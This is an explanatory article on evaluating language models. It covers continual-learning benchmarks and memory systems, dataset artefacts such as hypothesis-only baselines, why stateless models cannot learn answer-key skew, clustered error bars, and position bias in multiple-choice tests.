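Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored a total of 22.05 out of 40 on the database task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, compared with 8.20 when it was reset each time. It therefore achieved 13.85 of the 31.80 points it could have gained over the reset score, a normalized gain of 43.6%.

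### Where the best system improved

Among the 12 combinations of model and memory tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full task history in its context and no other memory had the highest average gain, at 25.4%. The published totals for each task show that nearly half of this average comes from one of the six domains.

| Domain | Items | What a system can learn | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
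| Sales forecasting | 12 | How demand for furniture grows in three cities | 71% |
| Database querying | 40 | The names, units and layout of a database | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels transmitters use, including silent ones | 24% |
| Software engineering | 19 | The layout and conventions of two code repositories | 23% |
| Disease forecasting | 20 | What affects survival across five biased studies | 7% |
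| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

Without sales forecasting, the average would be about 16%. The gains in poker and disease forecasting are too small to distinguish from zero. In the disease task, systems receive no score between items. This seems to conflict with the team's requirement for feedback and may help explain why the systems learned so little.

The percentages also make the systems look worse than they are, because nobody could reach 100%. A perfect score in the database task would require answering all 40 questions without a single query. Snorkel AI was still working on human scores for some of the tasks in late 2026, so we don't yet know how a person would compare.

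### Plain context and separate memory

The systems with separate memory used it in several ways. In the notepad version, the model kept its own notes and read them at the start of each step. Mem0, a memory product, extracted memories automatically and retrieved the ten most relevant. ACE kept a playbook of lessons and revised it after each item. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex kept one long conversation and condensed it as it grew.

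| Model | Gain with plain full context | Gain with other memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | Claude Code 23.9%, notepad 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6%, notepad 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | Notepad 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory, but a fairer summary is that no memory system clearly beat plain context overall, and some did much worse. ACE clearly did worse than the same model with plain context, gaining less than half as much and costing $62.80 per full run compared with $18.40. Mem0's average gain and cost were almost the same as those of plain context. On the database task alone, Mem0 captured 36% of the available gain, compared with 24% for the same model with plain context. The margins of error on the averages are mostly between three and nine percentage points.

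Newer models might give different results, but nobody had published any by late November 2026. The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same 12 systems, although the company's other leaderboards already included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Its figures differ slightly from the paper's. Claude Code ties with plain context for the highest gain, at 24.1%, and Mem0 beats plain context with GPT-5.4, 22.4% to 18.9%. Stronger models won't necessarily gain more. Claude Opus 4.7, which is larger than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5% with plain context.

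ByteDance's Seed research team tested some newer models in a different way in *EdgeBench* (2026). It gave them 12 hours in each of 134 task environments and found that average performance over time closely followed a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β sets how quickly it rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are 55 points, 0.8 hours and 0.93. With these values, the score is about 30 after one hour and 51 after twelve, and another twelve hours would add only about two points. This suggests that experience within a session soon brings diminishing returns. But a model with more time can also make more attempts, and the curve doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of this extra work. A stateless run would separate the two.

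### Stale beliefs and recent surprises

Records of individual runs show what goes wrong. In the sales task, one system had to forecast demand for a king-size bed frame in New York. After scoring 0.945 in one round, it judged its forecast too high and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. It then scored 0.936, judged that forecast too low, and predicted growth of 16% a year. This raised its forecast for 2039 from 228 to 499, even though the two scores were almost the same. The system was reacting to the latest result and neglecting what it had seen of the long-run trend.

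The opposite failure is to keep a belief after a change in the database has made it wrong. Asawa said in his talk that the systems are notified of the change and also find out when their answers are wrong, but the team found that they often kept early, mistaken beliefs. He suggested that a model may be confident in notes it has already written and so find them harder to revise. He called this an intuition and said he would have to examine specific failures to be sure.

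A system can also have the right notes and fail to use them. In the fifteenth study of the disease task, a system with a notepad had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The study lacked the variables that defined 28 of those groups, but earlier studies had included them. The system decided that the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates. It received almost no credit for that item.

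These are problems of stability and plasticity, although no weights changed. Asawa and colleagues measured the two separately by splitting each system's gain between the first item after conditions changed, when it had only old experience to rely on, and later items. Plain context with GPT-5.4 and ACE gained almost nothing on the first items. Most of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Storing experience as text prevents new training from overwriting old abilities, but a system still has to decide which old lessons apply.

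### Notes that help when the same task returns

Companies that sell memory systems report larger improvements. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Spark, a product of their employer, The Memory Company, on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another model and succeeds if it leaves the bank's database in the correct state.

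The agent attempted every task four times. In the baseline condition, it could search about 700 documents on the bank's policies but kept nothing between attempts. In the "experience" condition, it learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a note for later use. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With Mistral Large, an open-weight model, experience raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and instruction to 2.6 times. With Claude Sonnet 5, instruction raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. These averages include the first attempt, when the agent had almost no stored notes.

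However, the tasks were identical on every attempt. A note containing the correct actions is close to an answer key for the next attempt, so the experiment mainly tests whether the agent can find and apply a stored solution. The accountant needs this ability when she asks about her quarters again, but the result is weaker evidence that the agent would do better on new problems. The gain metric in Continual Learning Bench was designed to detect that kind of improvement.

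The agent also had difficulty finding and applying solutions. The Mistral baseline never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With instruction, the agent solved 22 of those at least once, but the other 62 remained unsolved even after it had received the correct actions.

In a second experiment, each model read notes from the other model's instruction run. Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's. With notes, a company could therefore replace its model and keep what the old one had learned, whereas an update to one model's weights can't normally be copied into a different model. However, Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model's notes made another do worse than it did without notes. They released their data and test software, so others can check the results, but the only measurements so far come from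 the company that makes the product.

### Notes and weight updates on the same tasks

Neither Continual Learning Bench nor *Learning on the Job* tested a system that changes its weights, so they can show how well notes work but not whether weight updates would work better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the July comparison of eight methods, is more helpful here. Two of its methods, GEPA and ACE, only rewrote text in the context.

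GEPA did better on the changed Wikipedia facts than any method that updated the weights. It wrote the new facts into the instructions and scored 0.24 in the last stage. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, because the reward covered only the changed ones. Formatting errors in the dataset make both results uncertain.

Text did worse when the lesson was spread thinly over many examples. In the share-price test, each annual report contained only a weak clue, so a system had to combine many reports to benefit. ACE did fairly well on past years but failed to predict future ones. GEPA added advice about financial analysis that would have suited any year, and its predictions got worse. Self-distillation, which changes the weights, improved on future years, although there was little data by the end. Patel would expect weights to have an advantage in this kind of case.

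Stored notes and weight updates both helped in a set of email tasks where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. On three-step tasks, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised the rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%. We can't tell from these results which approach is better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts rather than its own experience. On ten-step tasks, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

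The researchers conclude that rewriting text is not enough for most kinds of change. Their evidence comes almost entirely from one 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models are usually better at using what is in their context, so frontier models might need weight updates less often than this comparison suggests.

### The forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. By late November, no one had publicly shown one that works by updating the weights. The prediction still looks too optimistic if we count memory stored as text, because the best published system captured only a quarter of the available gain on Continual Learning Bench. However, that result comes from models released in the first half of the year, and "satisfying" is too vague to test exactly.

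Patel made a more cautious forecast in December 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He compared it to in-context learning, which still had room to improve years after GPT-3. Google Research's sleep framework fits the first part of his forecast reasonably well, although it is a research method, not a feature customers can use. It is too early to judge the second part.

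Asawa thinks researchers will find easy improvements in text-based memory for another year or two, but that weight-based methods will do better in the long run. He doubts that weights trained with today's methods are suited to continual updating, so he would retrain from scratch, starting with a stage that teaches the model how to learn. His benchmark can't yet test his view, because its longest task has 120 items and a person in a job keeps learning through thousands.

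## Can a fixed model pick up a pattern that runs through a test set?

Asawa and colleagues deliberately gave the items in their benchmark a shared structure that a system could learn as it worked through them. Most test sets also contain unintended patterns that evaluators don't want a system to learn, such as the longest option usually being correct. This worry dates from before chat assistants, when researchers trained a separate model for almost every test.

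### Datasets that models solved from half the question

In the late 2010s, researchers typically trained a model on one split of a dataset and tested it on another. The same people had usually written both splits in the same way, so both contained the same accidental patterns. A model could learn these patterns in training and then score higher on the test by using them.

The best-known cases come from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each type. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock. The neutral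 one was that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for them.

Many workers used the same tricks. They negated something to get a contradiction, added a purpose to get a neutral sentence, and replaced details with vaguer words to get an entailed one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It never saw the premises, so it could not judge how the hypotheses related to them, but it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

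Hypothesis length also helped predict the label in SNLI. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. The instructions given to annotators may have caused some of these patterns. In their sample item, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and both of those words became strong signs of entailment in the dataset.

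Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their model beat the most common label on six of them and gained nothing on the other four. These are five of the ten:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis alone | Most common label | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
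| SPR | Templates filled in by software | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | School science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| FN+ | Sentences with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| SICK | Existing sentences rewritten by rules | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, a model that ignored the premise, half of every item, did better than any published system. On FN+, the artefacts added less than four points, so the good results there must have come mostly from other sources. Poliak and colleagues note that some success without the premise may be legitimate, because a model can use general knowledge to judge that a hypothesis is unlikely.

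To see how much the best systems of the day relied on artefacts, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The strongest of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, so its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability. But it still did far better than guessing on the second group, where the wording of the hypothesis was unhelpful or misleading, so it had also learned a good deal about inference.

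Researchers built later datasets to remove the shortcut. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models did poorly on its adversarially collected items, although a leading full model was not much better than them on the two harder rounds. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models to look for artefacts, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

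Gururangan and colleagues note that artefacts do not make any single item wrong. The sentence about not taking money is a valid contradiction, but too many of the contradictions contain a negation. A model can learn this pattern only from many labelled examples, and SNLI supplied about 550,000 items, most of them for training. The classifiers of 2018 had learned the artefacts before the test, and their weights were fixed while they took it, as a released chat model's are.

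Evaluators now usually give the test questions to a released model without training it on a matching split. Habits from the model's original training can still happen to fit the test, but the model would have to learn any pattern found only in the new test from the test itself.

### Why one answer cannot depend on the other questions

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 multiple-choice questions to a model with fixed weights w. Each question goes into a fresh context, and the system has no memory store. This is a frozen system, so the probability of an answer y_i depends only on x_i, the full text of question i with its options and instructions. If we write that probability as p_w(y_i | x_i), the probability of a whole set of answers is a simple product:

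P(y_1, …, y_n | x_1, …, x_n) = p_w(y_1 | x_1) × … × p_w(y_n | x_n)

The probability that the model gives a particular answer to question 37 doesn't depend on the other questions or the answer key. It would stay the same if the evaluator reversed the order of the test, replaced the other 99 questions or rewrote the key.

This conclusion follows from the set-up, so it holds however capable the model is, and no experiment on a stateless system could refute it. A model given only question 37 can see which option is longest, but not that the longest option was correct in most of the other questions, because that information is not in its input. A very capable model might suspect the pattern, but it would be relying on what it already knew about other tests.

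The answer key does affect the score. If k_i is the correct answer to question i, then

expected score = (1/n) Σ_i p_w(k_i | x_i)

A pattern across the questions therefore cannot change how the model behaves, but it can change how many points that behaviour earns.

### The same knowledge at 55% and 82%

Suppose the correct answer is B in 70% of the questions, and A, C and D are each correct in 10%. A model knows the answers to 40% of the questions, with the same mix of letters as in the rest of the test, and guesses evenly among the four options on the others. Its expected score is

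0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55

A system that could learn the skew and guess B whenever it did not know would get 70% of its guesses right:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82

The 27-point difference has nothing to do with knowledge of the subject. If the system found out the correct answer after each question, it would learn the skew quickly. After ten questions, B would be the most frequent correct answer about 98% of the time.

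The fixed model cannot move from 55% to 82% during the test. But another fixed model might already favour B when it is unsure. If it guesses B with probability b and divides the rest evenly among the other letters, its expected score is

0.40 + 0.60 × (0.10 + 0.60b) = 0.46 + 0.36b

This gives 46% for a model that never guesses B and 82% for one that always does. The evaluator can't tell from a score of 82% whether the system learned the skew during the test or already tended to guess B. If the system was stateless, only the second explanation is possible.

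An answer key that is 70% B is extreme, but skewed keys do arise naturally. In *Guess where*, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel found that people writing a single question prefer to put the correct answer in a middle position over an end position, by as much as three or four to one. At three to one, B and C would each be correct 37.5% of the time, and always guessing B would raise the score in the example from 55% to 62.5%.

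A person could discover the skew without any feedback. If she were sure of 40 answers out of 100, about 28 would be B, and she could reasonably guess B for the rest. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) showed that balancing the key, the usual remedy for skew, has a similar weakness. The publishers of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, appeared to balance each section so that every position was correct about equally often. In ten published tests, the correct answer was never in the same position more than three times in a row.

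A test-taker can exploit this by answering every question she can, counting how often she has used each position, and choosing the least-used position for all the remaining questions. In simulations, this added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, about 50% more than the estimated benefit of coaching. The simulated students knew for certain which of their answers were right, so real ones would probably gain less. A stateless model would gain nothing, because it can't count its earlier answers.

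Bar-Hillel and Attali recommend placing the correct answer at random in every question, which Israel's testing institute began to do in 1999 because of their work. No strategy based on position can then beat chance. Random placement is an easy precaution for anyone testing a language model, and it helps with both learned patterns and old habits. With a random key, the model in the example has an expected score of 55% whatever its value of b. But random placement doesn't change the wording of the options, so the longest one may still be correct too often.

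### Conditions that the argument needs

The independence argument is only as good as its assumptions about the test, and some failures are worse than others.

| Condition | How it can fail | Could a pattern across questions then affect the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Each question has a fresh context | The harness reuses a session | Yes, even without feedback |
| The system has no shared store | A memory feature saves notes between questions | Yes |
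| The weights stay the same | The provider changes the version during the test | Only if earlier questions influenced the new version |
| The model receives no feedback | The harness reports whether an answer was right | Yes, if the feedback reaches later questions |
| The same input gives the same probabilities | The server's workload alters the arithmetic | No |

In the first two cases, the system is no longer stateless. The third case is harder to notice. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that standard evaluation practice assumes a system changes only when a developer or user deliberately changes it, but an evaluator who reaches the model over the internet may never hear about such a change. If the provider switches versions overnight, the last 50 questions go to a different model from the first 50. The final score then doesn't measure either version, but the new one hasn't learned the skew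 in the answer key unless the provider trained it on the earlier questions. Evaluators can reduce the risk by requesting a specific dated version, if the provider offers one, and repeating a few early questions at the end.

Feedback on one question can affect a system's answers to later questions only if the system retains it. If the harness tells a stateless system that its answer was wrong and then clears the context, the next answer is unaffected. But feedback can matter within a question. A model that guesses evenly among four options is right 25% of the time, and letting it choose again from the other three after a wrong answer raises that to 50%. Its final answer then depends on the answer key for that question, but the model still has no information about the key for the others.

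Feedback can also reach the model through the evaluator. Suppose she sees a low score, notices that B is usually correct, adds "if unsure, choose B" to the instructions, and reruns the test. The weights are the same and every context is fresh, but x_i now contains something she learned from the whole test. She might do this less obviously by trying 20 versions of the instructions and keeping the one that scores best.

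Evaluators can check for leaks by placing the same 20 questions at the end of two long tests, one with a skewed answer key and one with a random key, and running each test many times. If the system is stateless, it should give each answer to those 20 questions equally often in both tests, apart from chance differences.

### Answers that vary with the server's workload

Strictly speaking, the answer to question 37 can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, because it processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the numerical results. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a typical program gets 0 if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts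 10²⁰, but 0.1 if it subtracts before adding the 0.1. The software may split up long sums differently depending on the batch size, which slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens.

Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the most probable token every time. In theory the answers should have been identical, but he got 80 different ones. They all agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while eight said "New York City", and more differences followed. With software that added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test on a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds for a workload that normally took 26.

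If an evaluator sends all 100 questions at once, the questions may therefore slightly affect one another's answers. The effect comes from the size of the batch, and He states explicitly that no information leaks between requests. The rounding errors would be the same whether the correct answers were all B or all D, so they add noise but give the model no information about the answer key. Evaluators comparing individual answers between runs still need to allow for this noise, because an answer can change even when the provider hasn't changed the model.

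### People learn while they take a test

A person working through 34 puzzles still remembers earlier ones when she reaches later ones. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025), in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, looked for learning in the results of 765 military recruits. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the recruits had to find the missing figure by working out the rules behind the grid. Several puzzles shared the same rules.

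For a puzzle that uses only one rule, their statistical model reduces to

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − α + kδ

Here θ is the person's ability, α is the difficulty of the rule when she first meets it, k is the number of earlier puzzles that used the rule, and δ is the effect of each one. A positive δ suggests learning, and a negative one suggests fatigue or fading interest. For a fixed language model that receives each puzzle in a fresh context, δ must be zero, because nothing in the system records k.

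For the recruits, δ was positive for one rule, in which a feature such as the size or number of figures changes step by step. Several other rules became harder with practice. A rule about adding or subtracting figures became harder on average, but the effect varied from person to person. Practice effects correlated with other measures of ability, which suggests that learning during the test is partly tied to intelligence. The evidence is not strong, because none of the statistical models that Lozano and colleagues compared fitted the data well. They call earlier research inconclusive, partly because many studies had made learning easier by giving feedback or showing the items more often.

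Other research partly supports the idea that people learn the rules. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* describes an experiment in which the effect of an item's position in the test was disrupted when new rules appeared, as we would expect if people had been getting better at the old ones. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* notes that the same person might solve a puzzle differently late in the test, so researchers have to take the puzzle's position into account.

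Patterns in a test set complicate human baselines, the scores that people get on the tests used for AI systems. A person who answers 100 questions in one sitting gets used to the format and may notice the skew in the answer key, while a stateless model answers every question as if it were the first. In the worked example, a person and a model could both know 40% of the answers, but the person could score 82% and the model 55%. An evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the person knew far more about the subject. On a long, tedious test, fatigue could lower the person's score instead.

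It wouldn't always be right to remove the person's advantage completely. Learning a real rule of reasoning from the first ten puzzles shows an ability that employers value, unlike learning that B is usually correct. Evaluators can make learning answer positions useless by placing correct answers at random and withholding feedback. To measure how much people gain from learning real rules, they could give each person the questions in a different random order and compare scores on early and late questions. For a comparison without practice, they could recruit more people and ask each only a few questions.

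Reports should at least describe how the human and AI tests differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to state important differences between the two tests, the resources people had, and the average time they spent. Reports should also include the number of questions in a sitting and any feedback given between them. It seems to be unknown how much human baselines on AI benchmarks rise with practice.

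### Independence and error bars

Because a stateless model answers each question separately, it is tempting to treat 100 questions as 100 independent pieces of evidence. That is justified for some purposes. In the example with a skewed key, the model always gets 40 questions right and has a 25% chance on each of the other 60. If the evaluator gives it the same test again, only the guesses vary, and the standard deviation of the score is

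√(60 × 0.25 × 0.75) / 100 = 3.4 percentage points

Usually, though, evaluators want to know how the model would do on similar questions that happen not to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a sample from a much larger imaginary collection. If the evaluator draws them independently, the standard error, which measures the expected size of the sampling error, is

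SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the proportion correct. For 55 correct answers out of 100, SE is about 5.0 points, and the usual 95% interval extends 9.8 points either way, from about 45% to 65%.

Miller shows that this uncertainty has two parts, one from the choice of questions and the other from randomness in the answers. Asking each question many times and averaging the results removes only the second part. In this example, it would reduce the standard error from 5.0 points to 3.7. Reducing it further would require more questions. The evaluator also has to average the repeated answers to each question before calculating the error, so that ten answers to one question aren't counted as ten separate questions.

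The formula is valid only if the evaluator drew the questions independently, and asking each one in a separate context doesn't ensure that. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage. If the passage is hard, the model will probably do badly on all of them, even though it never sees two of the questions together. In an extreme case, 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and the model always gets all five in a group right or all five wrong. The test then provides only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 11 points instead of 5.

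Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, adds a term for questions that succeed or fail together:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)

Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three tests.

| Test | What connects the questions | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
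|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | Same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The ordinary formula made the DROP result look three times as precise as it was, but it was nearly right for RACE-H. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction for each test, which software such as *evalci* (2026) can do. If a system learns during the test, clustering by passage is not enough, because an early answer can affect every later one. The evaluator then needs several complete runs in different orders. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs of each task for this reason.

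None of these calculations can detect an artefact that runs through the whole test. They estimate how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind, and those would have the same skew. More questions make the interval narrower but don't move it closer to what the model knows. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes much of the effect of the question difficulty they share, but not the effect of a difference in their guessing habits. On 10,000 questions with the 70% key, a model that knew 40% of the answers and always guessed B on the rest would score about 82%, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

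## How can dataset artefacts still change a fixed model's score?

The model that scores 82% by always guessing B learns nothing during the test. It already had that habit, and B happened to be the right answer to most of the questions. A fixed model's score can also mislead because the questions were in its training data, because it behaves differently when it recognises a test, or because its developers kept whichever version scored best. None of these problems requires the model to connect one question with another, so using a fresh context for each question doesn't prevent them.

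### Guessing habits

Suppose again that B is the correct answer to 70% of the questions and each other letter to 10%. Three models can each answer 40% of the questions correctly without guessing, and differ only in how they guess the rest.

| When unsure, the model | Score with the skewed key | Average score with a random key |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses B | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 82% | 55% |
| Guesses evenly | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55% | 55% |
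| Always guesses A | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 46% | 55% |

A leaderboard would put 36 points between the first and last of these models, although they know the same amount. In general, a model that knows a share k of the answers, and guesses letter j with probability q_j when that letter is correct in a share g_j of the questions, has

expected score = k + (1 − k) Σ_j q_j g_j

Option length works the same way. If the longest option is correct in 70 of 100 questions, a model that picks the longest option whenever it is unsure also scores 82%. It could have learned to do this from other exams in its training text, even if that text did not include this one.

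Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test can change a real model's score. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that moving every correct answer to D cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, from 67.2% to 60.9%. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found score gaps of roughly 13% to 75% between orderings, depending on the model and the test.

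Language models now write many test questions, and their answer keys can also be skewed. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time. If those answers were split equally between B and C, always guessing C would raise the score in the example from 55% to 64%. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them used D too rarely. A test written by one model could therefore raise the scores of other models that tend to choose the same letters.

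Evaluators can detect such a habit by moving the correct answers and checking whether the score changes. The model that always guesses B would score 100% if every correct answer were at B and 40% if none were. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did this with about 14,000 MMLU questions. They ran the test once for each answer position, with every correct answer in that position, and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. They also tried translated versions of the test and a prompt that asked the model to think step by step.

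| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, which is true of the extremes, but Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-32B when both answered immediately. Good results in English also don't guarantee good results in other languages, as GPT-5.2's results in Chinese show. Qwen3-32B, which did well in both English and Chinese when it worked step by step, had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. The smallest gaps in the table may partly reflect chance, because each gap is the best of four scores minus the worst, which can never be negative.

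Models trained to reason at length before they answer seem to have much weaker position bias. Li and colleagues call them "nearly immune", though based on only two DeepSeek models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found that shuffling the options of an American law school entrance exam made no meaningful difference for eight more reasoning models. But most of these models scored too high for the test to reveal much bias. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly, so a preference for B could have lowered its score on only about a dozen. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tamba, who tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only in those that scored between roughly 60% and 95%. The two small models in Ku's study are more informative, because they scored only 57% and 63%.

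Evaluators can remove the option letters as well as placing the correct answers at random. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replaced each letter with a dash and asked the model to write out the full answer, which software matched to the nearest option. Across 13 open models, this cut the variance between orderings of the options to about a third and lowered average scores only slightly.

### Answering without the question

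Shuffling the answer options changes their order but not their wording. If right answers tend to be worded differently from wrong ones, a model can still do better than chance without understanding the question. Evaluators can check for this by hiding the question and giving the model only the options. This is a partial-input baseline, like the 2018 classifiers that labelled hypotheses without access to their premises.

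In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer choices from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where the model picks the continuation of a passage. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two probably differ in style.

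To test whether the models had remembered the answers, Balepur and colleagues showed them the question with the right answer printed four times, as A, B, C and D. Only a model that remembered the original letter could beat guessing, and the models almost never did. On two of the three tests, they also scored worse when they had to judge each option alone, which suggests that they had been comparing the options with one another, for example by looking for the odd one out. The prompts included up to 25 solved examples, which could have taught the models some of this. But GPT-5 later scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, without seeing the questions or any examples.

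In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, it scored 41%, compared with 23% without this training and about 10% for guessing. I read the 13 points between guessing and the untrained score as what the model could get from the options using its existing knowledge and habits. The other 18 points came from patterns it had to learn from the dataset, and a fixed model can't learn those patterns while taking the test one question at a time.

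A study of a Ukrainian exam for judges separates position habits from clues in the wording. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, hid the questions and moved the correct answer to each position in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the answer at position j is just q_j, the rate at which it chooses that position. Those rates add up to one, so

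acc_A + acc_B + acc_C + acc_D = q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D = 1

If a model ignores the content, its accuracy averaged over the four answer positions is exactly 25%, however strongly it prefers one position. Any excess must come from the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the answer at A and 65.0% with it at D, and averaged 35.7% over all four positions, so it had both a strong preference for the last position and some ability to recognise the right answer. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference but averaged 50.2%.

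Without this correction, a preference for one answer position can easily be mistaken for recognition. Llama 3.1 8B's preference for A explains most of its apparent advantage over chance when the questions were hidden and the options were in their published order. It chose A for 92% of the items, and A was correct unusually often, so this preference alone would have earned 28.7%, compared with the model's actual score of 29.2%.

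However, choosing the right answer without the question may take real knowledge. One item in the exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A lawyer might recognise the first as the wording of the Civil Code without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) makes a similar point using 180 written explanations from three reasoning models. The explanations often included a guess at the missing question. On ARC, when this led to a correct answer, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong.

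Other explanations were much less impressive. One item asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

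So a high score without the question doesn't prove that the test is bad, or that the model takes the shortcut when the question is there. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on the judges' exam with the questions, nearly twice its score without them. But a high score without the question does mean that the ordinary score could be partly due to something other than answering the question, and evaluators should report both scores.

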